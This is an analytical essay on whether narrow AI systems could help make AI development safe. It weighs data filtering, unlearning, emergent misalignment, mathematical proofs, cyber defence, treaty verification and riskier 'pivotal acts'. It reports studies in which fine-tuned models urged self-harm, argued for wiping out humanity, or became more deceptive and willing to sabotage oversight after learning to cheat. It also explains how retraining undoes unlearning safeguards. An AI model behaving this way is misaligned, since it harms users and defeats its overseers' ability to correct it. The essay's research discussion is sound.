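A model can score well above chance on the standard test without knowing the subject. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing at random should score 25 per cent, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. In a second version, they scored each answer separately so that the model could not compare them. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version. In subjects unrelated to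 biology, the filtered models showed no overall loss.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by training them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, but the models still resisted learning it. This took only about 17 hours on two advanced chips, so a determined attacker could easily do more training. Good text might be harder to find than computing power, however. Building the dataset and its accompanying tests cost more than $200,000, even though the material was a fairly harmless stand-in for real weapons research.

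Machine unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a trained model, is much easier to reverse. According to O'Brien and colleagues, attackers can consistently undo existing methods with at most a few hundred steps of further training. One of the best methods is circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes text about a forbidden subject. Its effect quickly wore off even when the model was trained on ordinary Wikipedia articles, while the filtered models still lacked the knowledge. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) also reports that training on a small amount of related text can rapidly restore supposedly forgotten knowledge, because some unlearning methods leave the network in a state that a small change to its weights can reverse.

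One explanation is that further training often makes only shallow changes to a finished model and leaves its existing knowledge in place. Unlearning can still be useful when the developer controls the model and users can only send it questions. But anyone who can download the model can also retrain it, and filtering the training data is currently the most durable safeguard of this kind against retraining.

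Filtering may also work better in larger models. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical knowledge by filtering out individual tokens instead of whole documents, which did less damage to the knowledge they wanted to keep. Filtering became more effective as models grew, across a hundredfold range of sizes. With the largest model, a developer would need about 7,000 times as much computing power to reach the same level of medical ability as without the filter.

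These results are strong evidence that a language model can be ignorant of one branch of science and still competent in others. It is less clear that ignorance would limit what a more capable system could do. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models did well on questions about facts they had never learned. A model with a search engine could find many of the missing facts. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented the models from using the passages they were given, but no defence withstood an attack that combined further training with a passage to read.

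Filtering also seems to work better on knowledge than on behaviour. When other researchers filtered toxic or otherwise harmful text out of training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the difference arises because a model needs precise facts to answer questions about viruses, and those facts come from a small share of its training text, whereas it can be rude or try to help with a crime without precise facts.

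The success with biology doesn't show that developers could carry out the proposal to keep an AI ignorant of people. The strictest biology filter discarded about eight per cent of the documents, but a filter that removed every document revealing how people think, what they want or how they mislead one another would discard most of what humans have written.

### Narrow training with broad effects

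A cheaper way to make a specialist is fine-tuning, which means training a finished general model further on one task. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that this can unexpectedly change how the model behaves outside that task. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. When asked questions unrelated to programming, the model then sometimes gave harmful answers. For example, it told users to electrocute themselves and argued for wiping out humanity. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

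The fine-tuned model behaved like this only some of the time. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026), a later replication, gives the original figures as 20 per cent of answers on eight questions chosen because the results were interesting, and 6 per cent on 48 questions chosen in advance.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) got similar results with other kinds of bad training. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice about subjects such as health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. When asked for ten ways to make money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice began its list with robbing a bank. Fine-tuning on correct advice about the same subjects had no such effect. The problem also appeared in reasoning models that never saw bad examples but received rewards for giving wrong answers.

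Wang and colleagues compared the models' internal activity before and after fine-tuning. Several patterns had become stronger, including one they linked to a "toxic persona". Strengthening this pattern in the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and weakening it in the misaligned models improved their behaviour. This suggests that fine-tuning had brought out a persona already present in the original model. Further training on just 200 harmless examples completely suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code.

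The character seems to come from the model's original training data. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for text that activated similar patterns in four open models, and found many stories about villains and domination. But fine-tuning a model on those documents did not reliably make it misaligned until the researchers rewrote them as instructions and replies.

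Later studies suggest that the spread has limits. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) used the model's internal activity before fine-tuning to measure how similar each question was to the fine-tuning data. The less similar the question, the less malicious the answers became. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average correlation between distance and malice was −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. This figure is somewhat inflated because it uses the layer of each network that gave the strongest correlation, but many other layers showed the same pattern. Changing the format of the training data but not its content, such as by rewriting medical advice as computer code, reduced misalignment by 52.5 per cent on average.

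Li and colleagues argue that their results count against the idea that the model switches to an evil character. Researchers still disagree about the cause. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out that the competing explanations rest on different models, data and training methods, so nobody has been able to test them against one another. They ran the same test on eight open models and 13 datasets, and found that two models with similar overall rates of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways.

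The effect is also far from universal. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but among 12 open models, only two became consistently misaligned after training on insecure code. Those two were very large, with 235 and 671 billion parameters, and larger models tended to be more susceptible. Three others became misaligned in one of two runs. In most cases, the models had almost finished learning the task before they became misaligned. By stopping training early, they could avoid the misalignment while keeping an average of 93 per cent of what the models had learned about the task.

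Emergent misalignment is not good evidence for Yudkowsky's view that one ability brings others with it, because the models became more prone to bad behavior in general without becoming more capable. A general model has already learned about crime, deception and science-fiction villains, so training it on one task can change how it uses that knowledge. AlphaFold has no such knowledge, so training it on incorrect protein structures would presumably just make it predict bad structures. The finding is therefore a warning about specialists made from general models, and is only weak evidence about systems that were narrow from the start.

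Even for specialists made from general models, the danger came from training on bad behaviour, which a careful developer would try to avoid but can still reward by accident. When Wang and colleagues let models learn to cheat on real programming tasks, the models became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight, though not broadly misaligned. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025), models that unlearned their refusals on one subject also became misaligned on others. Further training on those other subjects largely repaired the damage. Anyone who turns a general model into a specialist should therefore test it well outside its speciality.

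### Protein structures and competition mathematics

Specialist AI systems also have to be good enough to be worth building. Michaud and colleagues write that the most competent systems in any particular field are now general ones. This claim fits mathematics and programming well but doesn't hold in every field.

Predicting protein structure is the clearest exception. AlphaFold learns from amino acid sequences and from protein structures measured in the laboratory. A general language model can explain what a protein does and help a biologist plan an experiment, but the biologist would still use AlphaFold or a similar program to predict the structure. Most of the useful information is in the sequences and measured structures, so training AlphaFold on history or law would not help much.

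In competition mathematics, by contrast, general models have at least caught up with specialised systems. In 2024, two specialised systems from Google DeepMind, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together scored 28 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, one point short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the systems spent up to three days on some of them. In 2025, a version of Google's general model Gemini scored 35, enough for gold, as did an experimental general model from OpenAI. Both worked in ordinary language and within the contest's time limits. The problems differed between the two years, so the scores aren't directly comparable. OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts of 2026 went beyond competition problems into research.

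Even the specialised mathematics systems relied heavily on general ones. AlphaProof included a language model pretrained on a large amount of text. Michaud and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a formal-proof model that its developers made by fine-tuning a general model.

Mathematics seems ideal for a specialist system because its rules are exact, a machine can check each proof, and the system can practise on as many problems as it can generate. Protein structure prediction has a fixed kind of question and a clear measure of success, but fewer of the other advantages. Even so, general models may have more of an advantage in mathematics because people have written so much about how to solve its problems. A general model can learn from the huge number of methods mathematicians have recorded, along with related ideas in physics and programming, whereas nobody has written down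 in words how to calculate a protein's shape from its sequence.

If this explanation is right, specialised systems should keep their lead where most of the useful information is in measurements or simulations, and where the system always answers the same kind of question. The best chess programs, for example, are still specialised systems that learn mainly from positions and games. Their lead will be smaller where success depends on choosing between many methods or understanding what somebody wants. But a general model can use a specialised system when it needs one. A laboratory might get the best results from a general agent that uses AlphaFold, and that combination would not be narrow.

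### Why stronger systems could be different

Developers can already build systems that far outperform people in some fields and have no ability outside them. They can also leave a small language model without knowledge of a particular branch of science. But nobody has yet removed a broad skill, such as understanding people or making long-term plans, from a leading general model while leaving its other abilities intact.

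Most of the relevant experiments used small models. The Llama model that Michaud and colleagues pruned had about one billion parameters and the filtered biology models had 6.9 billion, while the largest model in Schreiber and Goldstein's study had 671 billion. Filtering became more effective as models grew, which is good for narrow AI, but larger models seemed more prone to emergent misalignment. The second trend depends heavily on a few very large models, and neither trend is certain to continue.

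The filtering experiments also measure what a model fails to learn from its training data, but a much stronger system might work out some of the missing knowledge by itself. An AI that could do decades of original biology in a month might rediscover virology without ever having read about viruses, though a small language model will not. Yudkowsky's argument is about systems that can invent the concepts they need for a new field, and none of the models in the filtering or pruning experiments came close to being able to do that.

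The difficulties with today's models don't prove him right either. As the parity puzzle suggests, ordinary training may mix skills partly because developers have had little reason to keep them apart. If developers put as much effort into separating abilities as they now put into combining them, they might do much better, although a specialized system that took far more work to build might never catch up with the general ones.

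A more informative test would be to filter an entire subject out of a leading model's training data, give the finished model time and computing power, and see whether it could reconstruct the subject from neighbouring ones. Medicine would be hard to reconstruct without experiments, but a branch of mathematics or computer security might not be. If the model failed, that would be much better evidence for narrow AI than anything available now. A stronger model might still succeed, and the test would become more dangerous to run as models became more capable.

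## Which tasks would change the situation, and what ability they need

Limiting an AI's strong abilities to one domain would help only if that domain contained a task that could change the course of AI development. Besides alignment research, people have suggested proving theorems, securing computers, monitoring AI agreements, making people more intelligent, emulating brains and building machines out of molecules. Some of these tasks would leave developers racing as before even if everything went well, and others would need an AI that few people would trust enough to switch on.

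### Mathematical proof

In 2021, Yudkowsky knew of no pivotal act that consisted only of proofs. AI could prove few important theorems then, so nobody could say what would happen if it suddenly proved many. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that an unreleased model had written 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. About two months earlier, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* had presented ten results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the model attempted roughly 4,000 problems, and the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

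*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates the cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. It reports that OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63 per cent of the 372 problems, or about 234, and special cases of another 27 per cent.

One of the most important results concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The zeros that matter lie in a strip of complex numbers with real parts between 0 and 1. According to the Riemann Hypothesis, they all lie on the centre line, at 1/2. Mathematicians had previously excluded zeros only from a thin, narrowing part of the strip. The new proof excludes them from a quarter of it, where the real part is above 7/8 or, by symmetry, below 1/8. Leech and colleagues call this unprecedented if true and rate its practical use as "none". Some algorithms, such as a test for whether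 a number is prime, could then give certain answers, but the existing versions that rely on chance are already fast.

Much of the collection has not yet been verified in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, like the checker in the provability oracle dialogue. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) counted only 127 solved problems with such a check. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) later put the share at about 42 per cent of the main results, or roughly 156. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, although Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal in advanced mathematics.

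Some results also depend on others. One manuscript claims that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. But its proof relies on two unconfirmed results from the same collection. OpenAI consulted an independent group of mathematicians about how to publish the manuscripts, but International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the group has not endorsed the findings.

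Even a computer-checked proof can cause confusion. In September, OpenAI released a written solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow, along with a proof in Lean. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then found that the two did not match. Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem, but by a different argument from the one in the paper. Mathematicians told NPR that they believed the proof but had learned very little from it (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026). That would be a serious limitation in alignment, because developers need to understand why a design is safe so that they can notice when its assumptions fail.

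None of these results has given any developer a reason to stop racing or a way to stop a competitor, so Yudkowsky's claim has held up so far. But the results are a fairly weak test of it, because mathematicians chose most of these problems long ago for reasons unrelated to AI. A pivotal theorem, if there is one, might be a dull statement about software that no mathematician would think to include in such a list.

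If somebody stated one, AI might still fail to prove it. The 372 families are about 9 per cent of the 4,000 problems. The success rate may be higher, since OpenAI published only the results it judged significant, but it has not released the list of problems the model failed to solve. People who needed one particular theorem would be in a worse position than a company that could publish whichever proofs succeeded.

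OpenAI's claims of 26 October come closer to having practical consequences. One is a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns SAT, the problem of setting variables to true or false so that a set of conditions is satisfied. The hypothesis says that for the standard version, with three variables in each condition, the worst-case time grows at least as fast as 2^(cn), where n is the number of variables and c is some fixed positive number. If it is false, then for every positive c, however small, there is an algorithm whose time grows no faster than 2^(cn). With a thousand variables and c = 0.01, 2^(cn) is only about a thousand.

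Such an algorithm could still be useless, because its running time may also include a fixed factor too large for any computer. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) adds that the result would not be a practical shortcut for every hard problem, and that independent experts were still examining it. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* mentions databases and computational biology among the fields that might eventually get better algorithms. A practical version would make the provability oracle far more useful than Bob thought. But careless developers would have the algorithm too, and it might help them design better chips, so it isn't clear that it would make the world safer.

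A third claim from that day, a proof that certain quantum theories of the kind physicists use have a sound mathematical basis, is even harder to assess. A committee of five physicists is keeping the 1,147-page manuscript private until it is convinced the proof is correct.

The release is also weak evidence of what a narrow system could do, because OpenAI says the results came from a frontier model, not a specialised prover. The company said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, but in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland advises treating this as unverified until other people can use the model and repeat the results. The release does suggest that proofs are becoming easy to produce, which matters most where people can already state what they want proved, as they sometimes can in computer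 security.

### Cyber defence

An AI for cyber defence would search programs for flaws, write repairs and test that the repairs didn't break anything else. This doesn't require superintelligence. In a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, that ended in 2025, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers hadn't known about. The systems combined language models with older code-analysis tools.

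Attackers and defenders both begin by finding flaws, so an AI that helps a hospital find weaknesses in its software would help a criminal find the same ones if he asked. Defenders then have to install every repair, which can take months on equipment that has to keep running, whereas an attacker may need only one flaw. General skill in mathematics can also be used for attacks. Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic used its Claude Mythos Preview model to discover weaknesses in cryptography, at a cost of $100,000 in tokens.

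Defenders do have some advantages. They have the original code, can search it for flaws before release, and can ask whoever wrote it what it is supposed to do. How much this helps depends on whether both sides' AIs tend to find the same flaws. Suppose a program has a hundred flaws, and its maker finds and repairs ninety. If an attacker's AI has an independent 50 per cent chance of finding each of the other ten, it has about a 99.9 per cent chance of finding at least one. But if it can find only flaws that the maker's AI also found, it will find none of them. These are invented extremes, and real systems probably lie somewhere in between.

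The second case is the main argument for letting defenders use a new model first. In September 2026, OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "critical" level of cyber ability under its own safety rules. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber abilities. OpenAI planned to widen access later. Restrictions like these give defenders some extra time, but only until another developer releases a comparable model without them, and the company decides who counts as a defender.

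A more permanent defence would be to prove that a program has no flaws of a certain kind. Researchers did this in 2009 for seL4, the small core of an operating system. The program has fewer than 10,000 lines of code, and the proof took about twenty person-years, including building the tools. If AI can now produce such proofs for a few hundred dollars, engineers could protect far more software. They would still have to define "secure" for each program, and the proof would not cover faulty hardware or an employee who gives away a password.

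Cheap, reliable cyber defence would make it harder for thieves to steal a powerful model and for a rogue AI to spread to other people's computers. This could be extremely valuable, and Critch's "immune system" would need something like it. But it would not stop a laboratory from training a dangerous AI on its own chips, so by Arbital's definition it is one useful contribution among many. It would be closer to pivotal if theft and escape were the only likely routes to disaster, which few people on either side of the debate believe.

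### Verifying agreements about AI

A verification tool would help states find hidden chips and tell whether people are using declared chips for permitted work. Most of this is narrow pattern recognition. One system might look for undeclared data centres in satellite images and electricity records, and another might compare customs forms with factory output to see where chips have gone missing. A third might measure a site's power use and network traffic to judge whether its chips are training a new model or running an old one.

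Scher and colleagues think their treaty would be technically sufficient if governments put it into effect today. It would at first rely on inspectors with continuing physical access to the chips, while members developed tamper-resistant monitors to go inside them. Better monitors would let people use more chips for harmless work with fewer inspections. Each state would have to be confident that the monitors were neither leaking its secrets nor hiding another state's cheating. AI provers might help, because a monitoring circuit can be small enough for engineers to specify exactly what it should do. Even with a proof about the design, states would have to confirm that the factory had built that design.

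A detection tool would not replace human inspectors. Suppose inspectors monitor 10,000 training runs, of which five break the rules. A detector that catches every violation and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of lawful runs would raise about 105 alarms, and about 100 of them would be false. The inspectors would have far fewer runs to examine, but it would be reckless to accuse another government because of one alarm. A state that wanted to cheat would also study the detector and design its runs to look lawful.

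Nuclear testing is a useful comparison. In the late 1950s, scientists could not reliably distinguish small underground tests from earthquakes, and the Soviet Union and the United States disagreed about how many inspections to allow. Their 1963 treaty therefore banned tests in the air, in space and under water but not underground. The United States paid for much seismology research, and an international network of monitoring stations later detected all six of North Korea's announced tests. In 1996, states agreed on a ban that covered underground tests. It has not entered into force because several countries that must ratify it, including the United States, have not done so.

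This history supports the gradualists' hope that a narrow technical advance can remove an obstacle to an agreement, but it also suggests that removing one obstacle may not be enough. Countries can also make the opposite mistake of signing an agreement without verification, as they did with the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. The Soviet Union joined it and then built an enormous secret weapons programme.

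Of the tasks that seem safe, verification is perhaps the most clearly connected to stopping dangerous projects. A system that classifies power readings has little ability to harm anyone, although governments could misuse it for surveillance. Verification helps only if governments want an agreement. Monitoring also becomes harder the longer they wait, so there may be a deadline.

### Making people more intelligent

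Arbital counts human enhancement as a pivotal act only if the best enhanced people are significantly smarter than the smartest people alive now. An expensive treatment that adds the equivalent of 5 IQ points and does not work reliably on people who are already very clever does not qualify.

The most developed method is embryo selection. Parents who use in vitro fertilisation can have several embryos tested and choose one using a polygenic score, which adds up the small estimated effects of many genetic variants. In 2019, Shai Carmi's group at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem estimated that selection with the scores then available would raise expected IQ by only about 2.5 points.

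Better scores would help, but less than one might expect. Suppose a score explained 10 per cent of the variation in IQ across a population. Siblings share many of their variants, so only about half of that variation would appear among one couple's embryos. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points, so the predicted differences between embryos would have a standard deviation of 15 × √0.05, or about 3.4 points. The best of ten embryos is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected gain is about 5 points, the same amount as in Arbital's example of an advance too small to matter. The real gain would probably be lower, because these scores partly measure the effects of the families people grew up in.

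Selecting embryos over many generations in the laboratory could have a much larger effect. Biologists would have to grow eggs and sperm from an embryo's cells, combine them into new embryos and repeat. Researchers have raised healthy mice from eggs grown out of stem cells, but by 2025 nobody had done the equivalent with people. Editing genes directly would require safely changing hundreds or thousands of variants. Doctors gave a baby the first personalised gene-editing treatment in 2025, but it corrected a single mutation and acted mainly in the liver.

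Narrow AI can already help with parts of this. For example, Google DeepMind's AlphaGenome predicts how a change in DNA affects the activity of nearby genes. But to predict intelligence well, researchers also need genetic data and test results from millions of people, and a better program cannot make up for missing data.

This approach would also be slow. If biologists needed ten years to develop a safe method, and the children began useful research at 25, the first contribution would arrive in about 36 years. AI might shorten the ten years, but not the 25. A method that worked on adults could help much sooner, but nobody knows of one that comes close to Arbital's standard, and inventing one might require an AI with a deep and general understanding of biology. Yudkowsky thinks such an AI would probably be fatal. The tools that score embryos and predict the effects of genes are much less worrying.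 Their main problem is that they would take decades to make a difference, if they ever did.

### Brain emulation

Emulated researchers could start work immediately, without having to grow up first. To create them, engineers would have to record a brain's structure in enough detail, work out how its cells behave, and build computers that could run the emulation.

In 1986, biologists mapped the wiring of the 302 neurons in a tiny worm, *C. elegans*. Nearly forty years later, nobody had a simulation that reproduced all of the worm's behaviour, partly because a wiring diagram does not show how strong each connection is or how chemical signals change it. In 2024, a large collaboration published a complete wiring diagram of the roughly 140,000 neurons in an adult fruit fly's brain. Another group used the diagram to build a simple simulation that correctly predicted which neurons take part in feeding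 and grooming. This was an advance, but still far from copying the memories and habits of one particular fly.

The next step up is much larger. In 2025, researchers published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's brain, with about 200,000 cells and more than 500 million connections. The images took up about 1.6 petabytes. A human brain is about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so images of a whole one at that resolution would take up nearly two million petabytes.

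Narrow AI has been essential to these maps. Image-recognition programs trace each neuron through thousands of thin slices, and people then correct their mistakes. The fly team estimated that its corrections took 33 person-years. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 600,000 times as many, so at the same rate the corrections would take about 20 million person-years. The programs would have to become so accurate that people hardly needed to check them, even though human neurons are longer and more complicated than a fly's.

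Tracing neurons doesn't seem to require an AI that understands people or pursues long-term goals. If the work could proceed at the pace of ordinary science, passively safe tools might be enough to achieve brain emulation. But this would probably take decades, and the scans might help somebody build an unaligned AI first. Arbital's limited AI would avoid the wait by using molecular machinery, but that brings most of the danger of nanotechnology.

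### Molecular nanotechnology

Discussions of pivotal acts often turn to nanotechnology because it would give its designer great physical power. If a self-copying machine the size of a bacterium weighed 10⁻¹⁵ kilograms and its numbers doubled every hour, one machine would become more than a million tonnes of them after about eighty hours, provided that raw materials and energy did not run out. Living cells prove that matter can copy itself at this scale. Designing such a machine requires an understanding of molecules, but not of politics or psychology. However, Arbital lists nanotechnology as pivotal only when it leads directly to something else, such as enhancing human intelligence or preventing hostile superintelligences.

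It is uncertain whether engineers could build machines much more powerful than living cells. Drexler argued in 1981 that scientists could learn to design proteins and use them to build better molecular tools, which would build better ones still. The chemist Richard Smalley objected that no mechanical "fingers" could place atoms one at a time, because the fingers would be too thick and the atoms would stick to them. Drexler answered that his machines would guide chemical reactions, as enzymes do, so they would not need to pick up single atoms.

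Protein design has since become a practical field, and David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. Programs can propose new proteins that stick to a chosen target, carry out some simple chemical reactions or assemble themselves into hollow cages. In 2022, South Korea approved a COVID-19 vaccine built on a computer-designed protein particle. The same year, Baker's group made protein parts that fit together as an axle and a rotor. The parts could turn, but only at random, with no fuel to drive them in one direction.

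Nobody has designed a protein machine that takes in raw materials and makes whatever product its user specifies, let alone one that copies itself outside a living cell. Designers usually have to make and test many candidates to find one that works, and protein-design programs are much better at predicting a protein's shape than how it will move or behave in a crowded cell. Proteins are also soft and mostly work in water, so using them to build hard, fast machines would require further inventions. In Yudkowsky's terms, today's programs recognise patterns well but do not invent the new concepts that he expects nanotechnology to need.

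These programs cannot perform a pivotal act, and most concerns about them involve misuse. However, an AI able to design and control nanomachines well enough to disable every dangerous project could not be passively safe.

### Three acts proposed for narrow AI

A forum post, *Three Minimum Pivotal Acts Possible by Narrow AI*, suggests that a specialised tool might let its operator hold back every AI laboratory while a team solved alignment. The tool would control nanotechnology, take over the world's computers, or persuade people of almost anything. The author considers the nanotechnology tool very unlikely to be built and gives the other two a medium chance.

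One critic replied that all three describe a superintelligent general AI. He did not think a system like GPT-3, which has no continuing memory or aims, could outwit every security expert or convince everybody. He added that training a system to be capable enough to do so would also give it some values. Another critic pointed out that the builders would have to align the specialist AI to stop it from killing them, so they might as well work on alignment directly.

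The author answered that the plan only had to buy time, and that AlphaGo came before more general game-playing systems. But beating one opponent at a game with fixed rules is far easier to separate from other skills than persuading the whole world. Since the exchange, agents built on language models have become able to pursue goals for days. This weakens the critic's claim that such models cannot act coherently, but it supports the critic's expectation that a system able to do these things would be a general agent.

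All three acts would also give one person enormous power over everyone else. The author hopes that absolute power would not corrupt that person completely, but relying on that seems very risky, whoever the person is.

### Weak effects and unsafe abilities

Proofs and cyber defence fall short mainly because they can do a great deal of good without stopping anyone from building a dangerous AI. Nanotechnology, mass persuasion and the seizure of computers are unsafe, because any ability that let an AI defeat every rival project would also let it defeat its operators.

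Verification, enhancement and emulation are harder to classify. Narrow tools could contribute to each fairly safely, and the result might be decisive. But verification needs governments to cooperate, and the other two need decades that developers may not have. An AI that could impose an agreement on unwilling governments, or invent a brain scanner in a few months, would bring back the safety problem.

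| Task | What the AI would do | Ability needed | Effect on AI development | State in late 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | Prove statements that people choose | Superhuman mathematics | No pivotal use known | Hundreds of claimed results, fewer than half computer-checked | Effect |
| Cyber defence | Find and repair flaws in software | Expert programming, which also helps attackers | Makes theft and escape harder | Useful tools, with restricted access to the strongest | Effect |
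| Verification | Find hidden chips and forbidden training | Mostly narrow pattern recognition | Could make a halt enforceable | Inspection is possible, but trusted monitors inside chips are not ready | Political will |
| Enhancement through embryos | Predict the effects of genes | Narrow prediction and a great deal of data | Possibly decisive | Expected gains of a few IQ points | Delay |
| Enhancement of adults | Invent a treatment | Broad, inventive biology | Possibly decisive, and sooner | No adequate method known | Safety, if AI has to invent it |
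| Brain emulation | Trace neurons and simulate them | Narrow for tracing, much broader for a rapid project | Possibly decisive | A whole fly brain and a cubic millimetre of mouse brain mapped | Delay, or safety if AI builds the equipment |
| Molecular nanotechnology | Design and control self-copying machines | Inventive engineering far beyond today's | Could stop every rival | Designed proteins, but no general-purpose machines | Safety |
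| Mass persuasion or seizure of computers | Overcome people's judgement or their security | Superhuman skill against people who resist | Could stop many rivals | No proposal that critics accept as narrow | Safety |

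## How the answer depends on alignment difficulty and competition

The value of narrow AI depends on how hard alignment is and on how much time competitors leave for using it. Developers who could easily align a general AI would have little reason to settle for a tool that repairs software or finds hidden chips. If nobody could align one, a narrow tool with even a modest chance of changing the situation might be the best option.

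### Two thresholds

The pivotal threshold is the lowest ability at which an AI could perform a pivotal act. The danger threshold is the lowest ability at which it could cause a catastrophe if it had the wrong aims. If the pivotal threshold is lower, a system between the two would be pivotal and passively safe. If the danger threshold is lower, every pivotal system could cause a catastrophe, so the outcome depends on whether its developers have aligned it.

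Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* describes a similar range as a "sweet spot", in which AI systems could greatly improve people's ability to deal with the alignment problem but could not take over, given the precautions people had taken. The danger threshold therefore depends partly on those precautions. Better computer security, for example, would raise the threshold because an AI would need more skill to escape, and AI could help improve that security.

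The pivotal threshold can change too. Carlsmith expects progress to come from many people and AI systems, none of which has to do anything dramatic, and calls this "a pivotal act by a thousand cuts". If he is right, no single system has to be strong enough to save the world. He also suggests that AI might be able to help countries coordinate before it can do alignment research, so different kinds of help may have different thresholds.

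If people can hold back AI development only for a limited time, Carlsmith thinks they should do it in the sweet spot, because earlier AI would help them less and later AI might already be able to take over. But he warns that a developer who races ahead and promises to slow down at the last moment may not do so, and that people might find restraint easier if they had practised it earlier.

Narrowness complicates this picture because a narrow AI's ability varies widely between domains. A system that was brilliant at chemistry but knew nothing about people or computers would have to be far better at chemistry than a general system before it became dangerous, and the same might be true before it became pivotal. Narrowing a system tends to raise both thresholds, and it creates a safe range only if the danger threshold ends up above the pivotal one.

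### A worked example

When the danger threshold is lower, developers have to compare risks. To use invented numbers, suppose a safe general AI has a 90 per cent chance of being pivotal and a safe narrow AI has a 30 per cent chance. Multiplying each figure by the chance that the system is safe gives the chance that it is both safe and pivotal.

| How hard alignment is | General AI: safe | General AI: safe and pivotal | Narrow AI: safe | Narrow AI: safe and pivotal |
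|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.30 |
| Hard, mainly because of generality | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.7 | 0.21 |
| Hard, because of power | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.03 |

If alignment is easy, the general AI is a much better choice, because the narrow one is only slightly safer. If alignment is hard and narrowness avoids most of the difficulty, the narrow AI is more than twice as likely to succeed. But if the difficulty comes from how powerful a system is, a narrow system strong enough to matter is just as hard to align as a general one, so developers give up usefulness without making alignment easier.

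With these figures, the narrow AI is the better choice only if it is more than three times as likely to be safe as the general AI. If the general AI had more than a one-in-three chance of being safe, even a perfectly safe narrow AI would do worse.

Whether the difficulty of alignment is an argument for narrow AI depends on why alignment is hard. Some of the difficulty may come from an AI's broad knowledge of people, which helps it deceive them, or from the villains in its training data, as emergent misalignment suggests. A narrow system could avoid much of that. But alignment may also be hard because any sufficiently powerful search for plans finds ways around its instructions, or because people can't learn from a failure that kills everyone. Narrowness helps much less with these problems. Yudkowsky gives both kinds of reasons for thinking alignment is hard.

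The products in the table also give every failure the same weight. If a safe system isn't pivotal, the danger remains but people can try again, whereas an unsafe system may cause a disaster that leaves no second chance. Let *v* be the chance that things still go well after somebody builds a safe system that isn't pivotal, and assume that an unsafe system always ends in disaster. When alignment is easy, the total chance of success is 0.81 + 0.09*v* with the general AI and 0.297 + 0.693*v* with the narrow one, so the narrow AI is better if *v* is above about 0.85. When the difficulty comes from generality, the narrow AI is better whatever *v* is. When the difficulty comes from power, the narrow AI is never better, and it equals the general AI only if *v* is 1.

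This comparison still ignores that an unsafe narrow system might do much less harm than an unsafe general one, which would count in favour of narrow AI. It also favours narrow AI too much by keeping the narrow system's chance of being pivotal at 30 per cent however hard alignment is. If harder alignment meant that people needed to take stronger action, that chance would fall. At 10 per cent, the narrow AI's 0.21 would become 0.07, below the general AI's 0.09.

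### Scales of difficulty

AI developers do not know which row of the table applies. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing training methods are largely sufficient for alignment, and the main dangers are misuse and social disruption. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is possible, but a large scientific and engineering effort could prevent it. In the pessimistic one, safety is essentially unsolvable, so nobody should build very advanced AI.

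In the optimistic scenario, people would mostly do better with a general AI, though they might still prefer narrow systems where they feared misuse. In the intermediate scenario, narrow tools could speed up safety research or give researchers more time. In the pessimistic scenario, narrow AI could not be a step towards safe general AI and would have to replace general AI altogether. Anthropic says that its job would then be to gather evidence that safety methods fail and to warn others.

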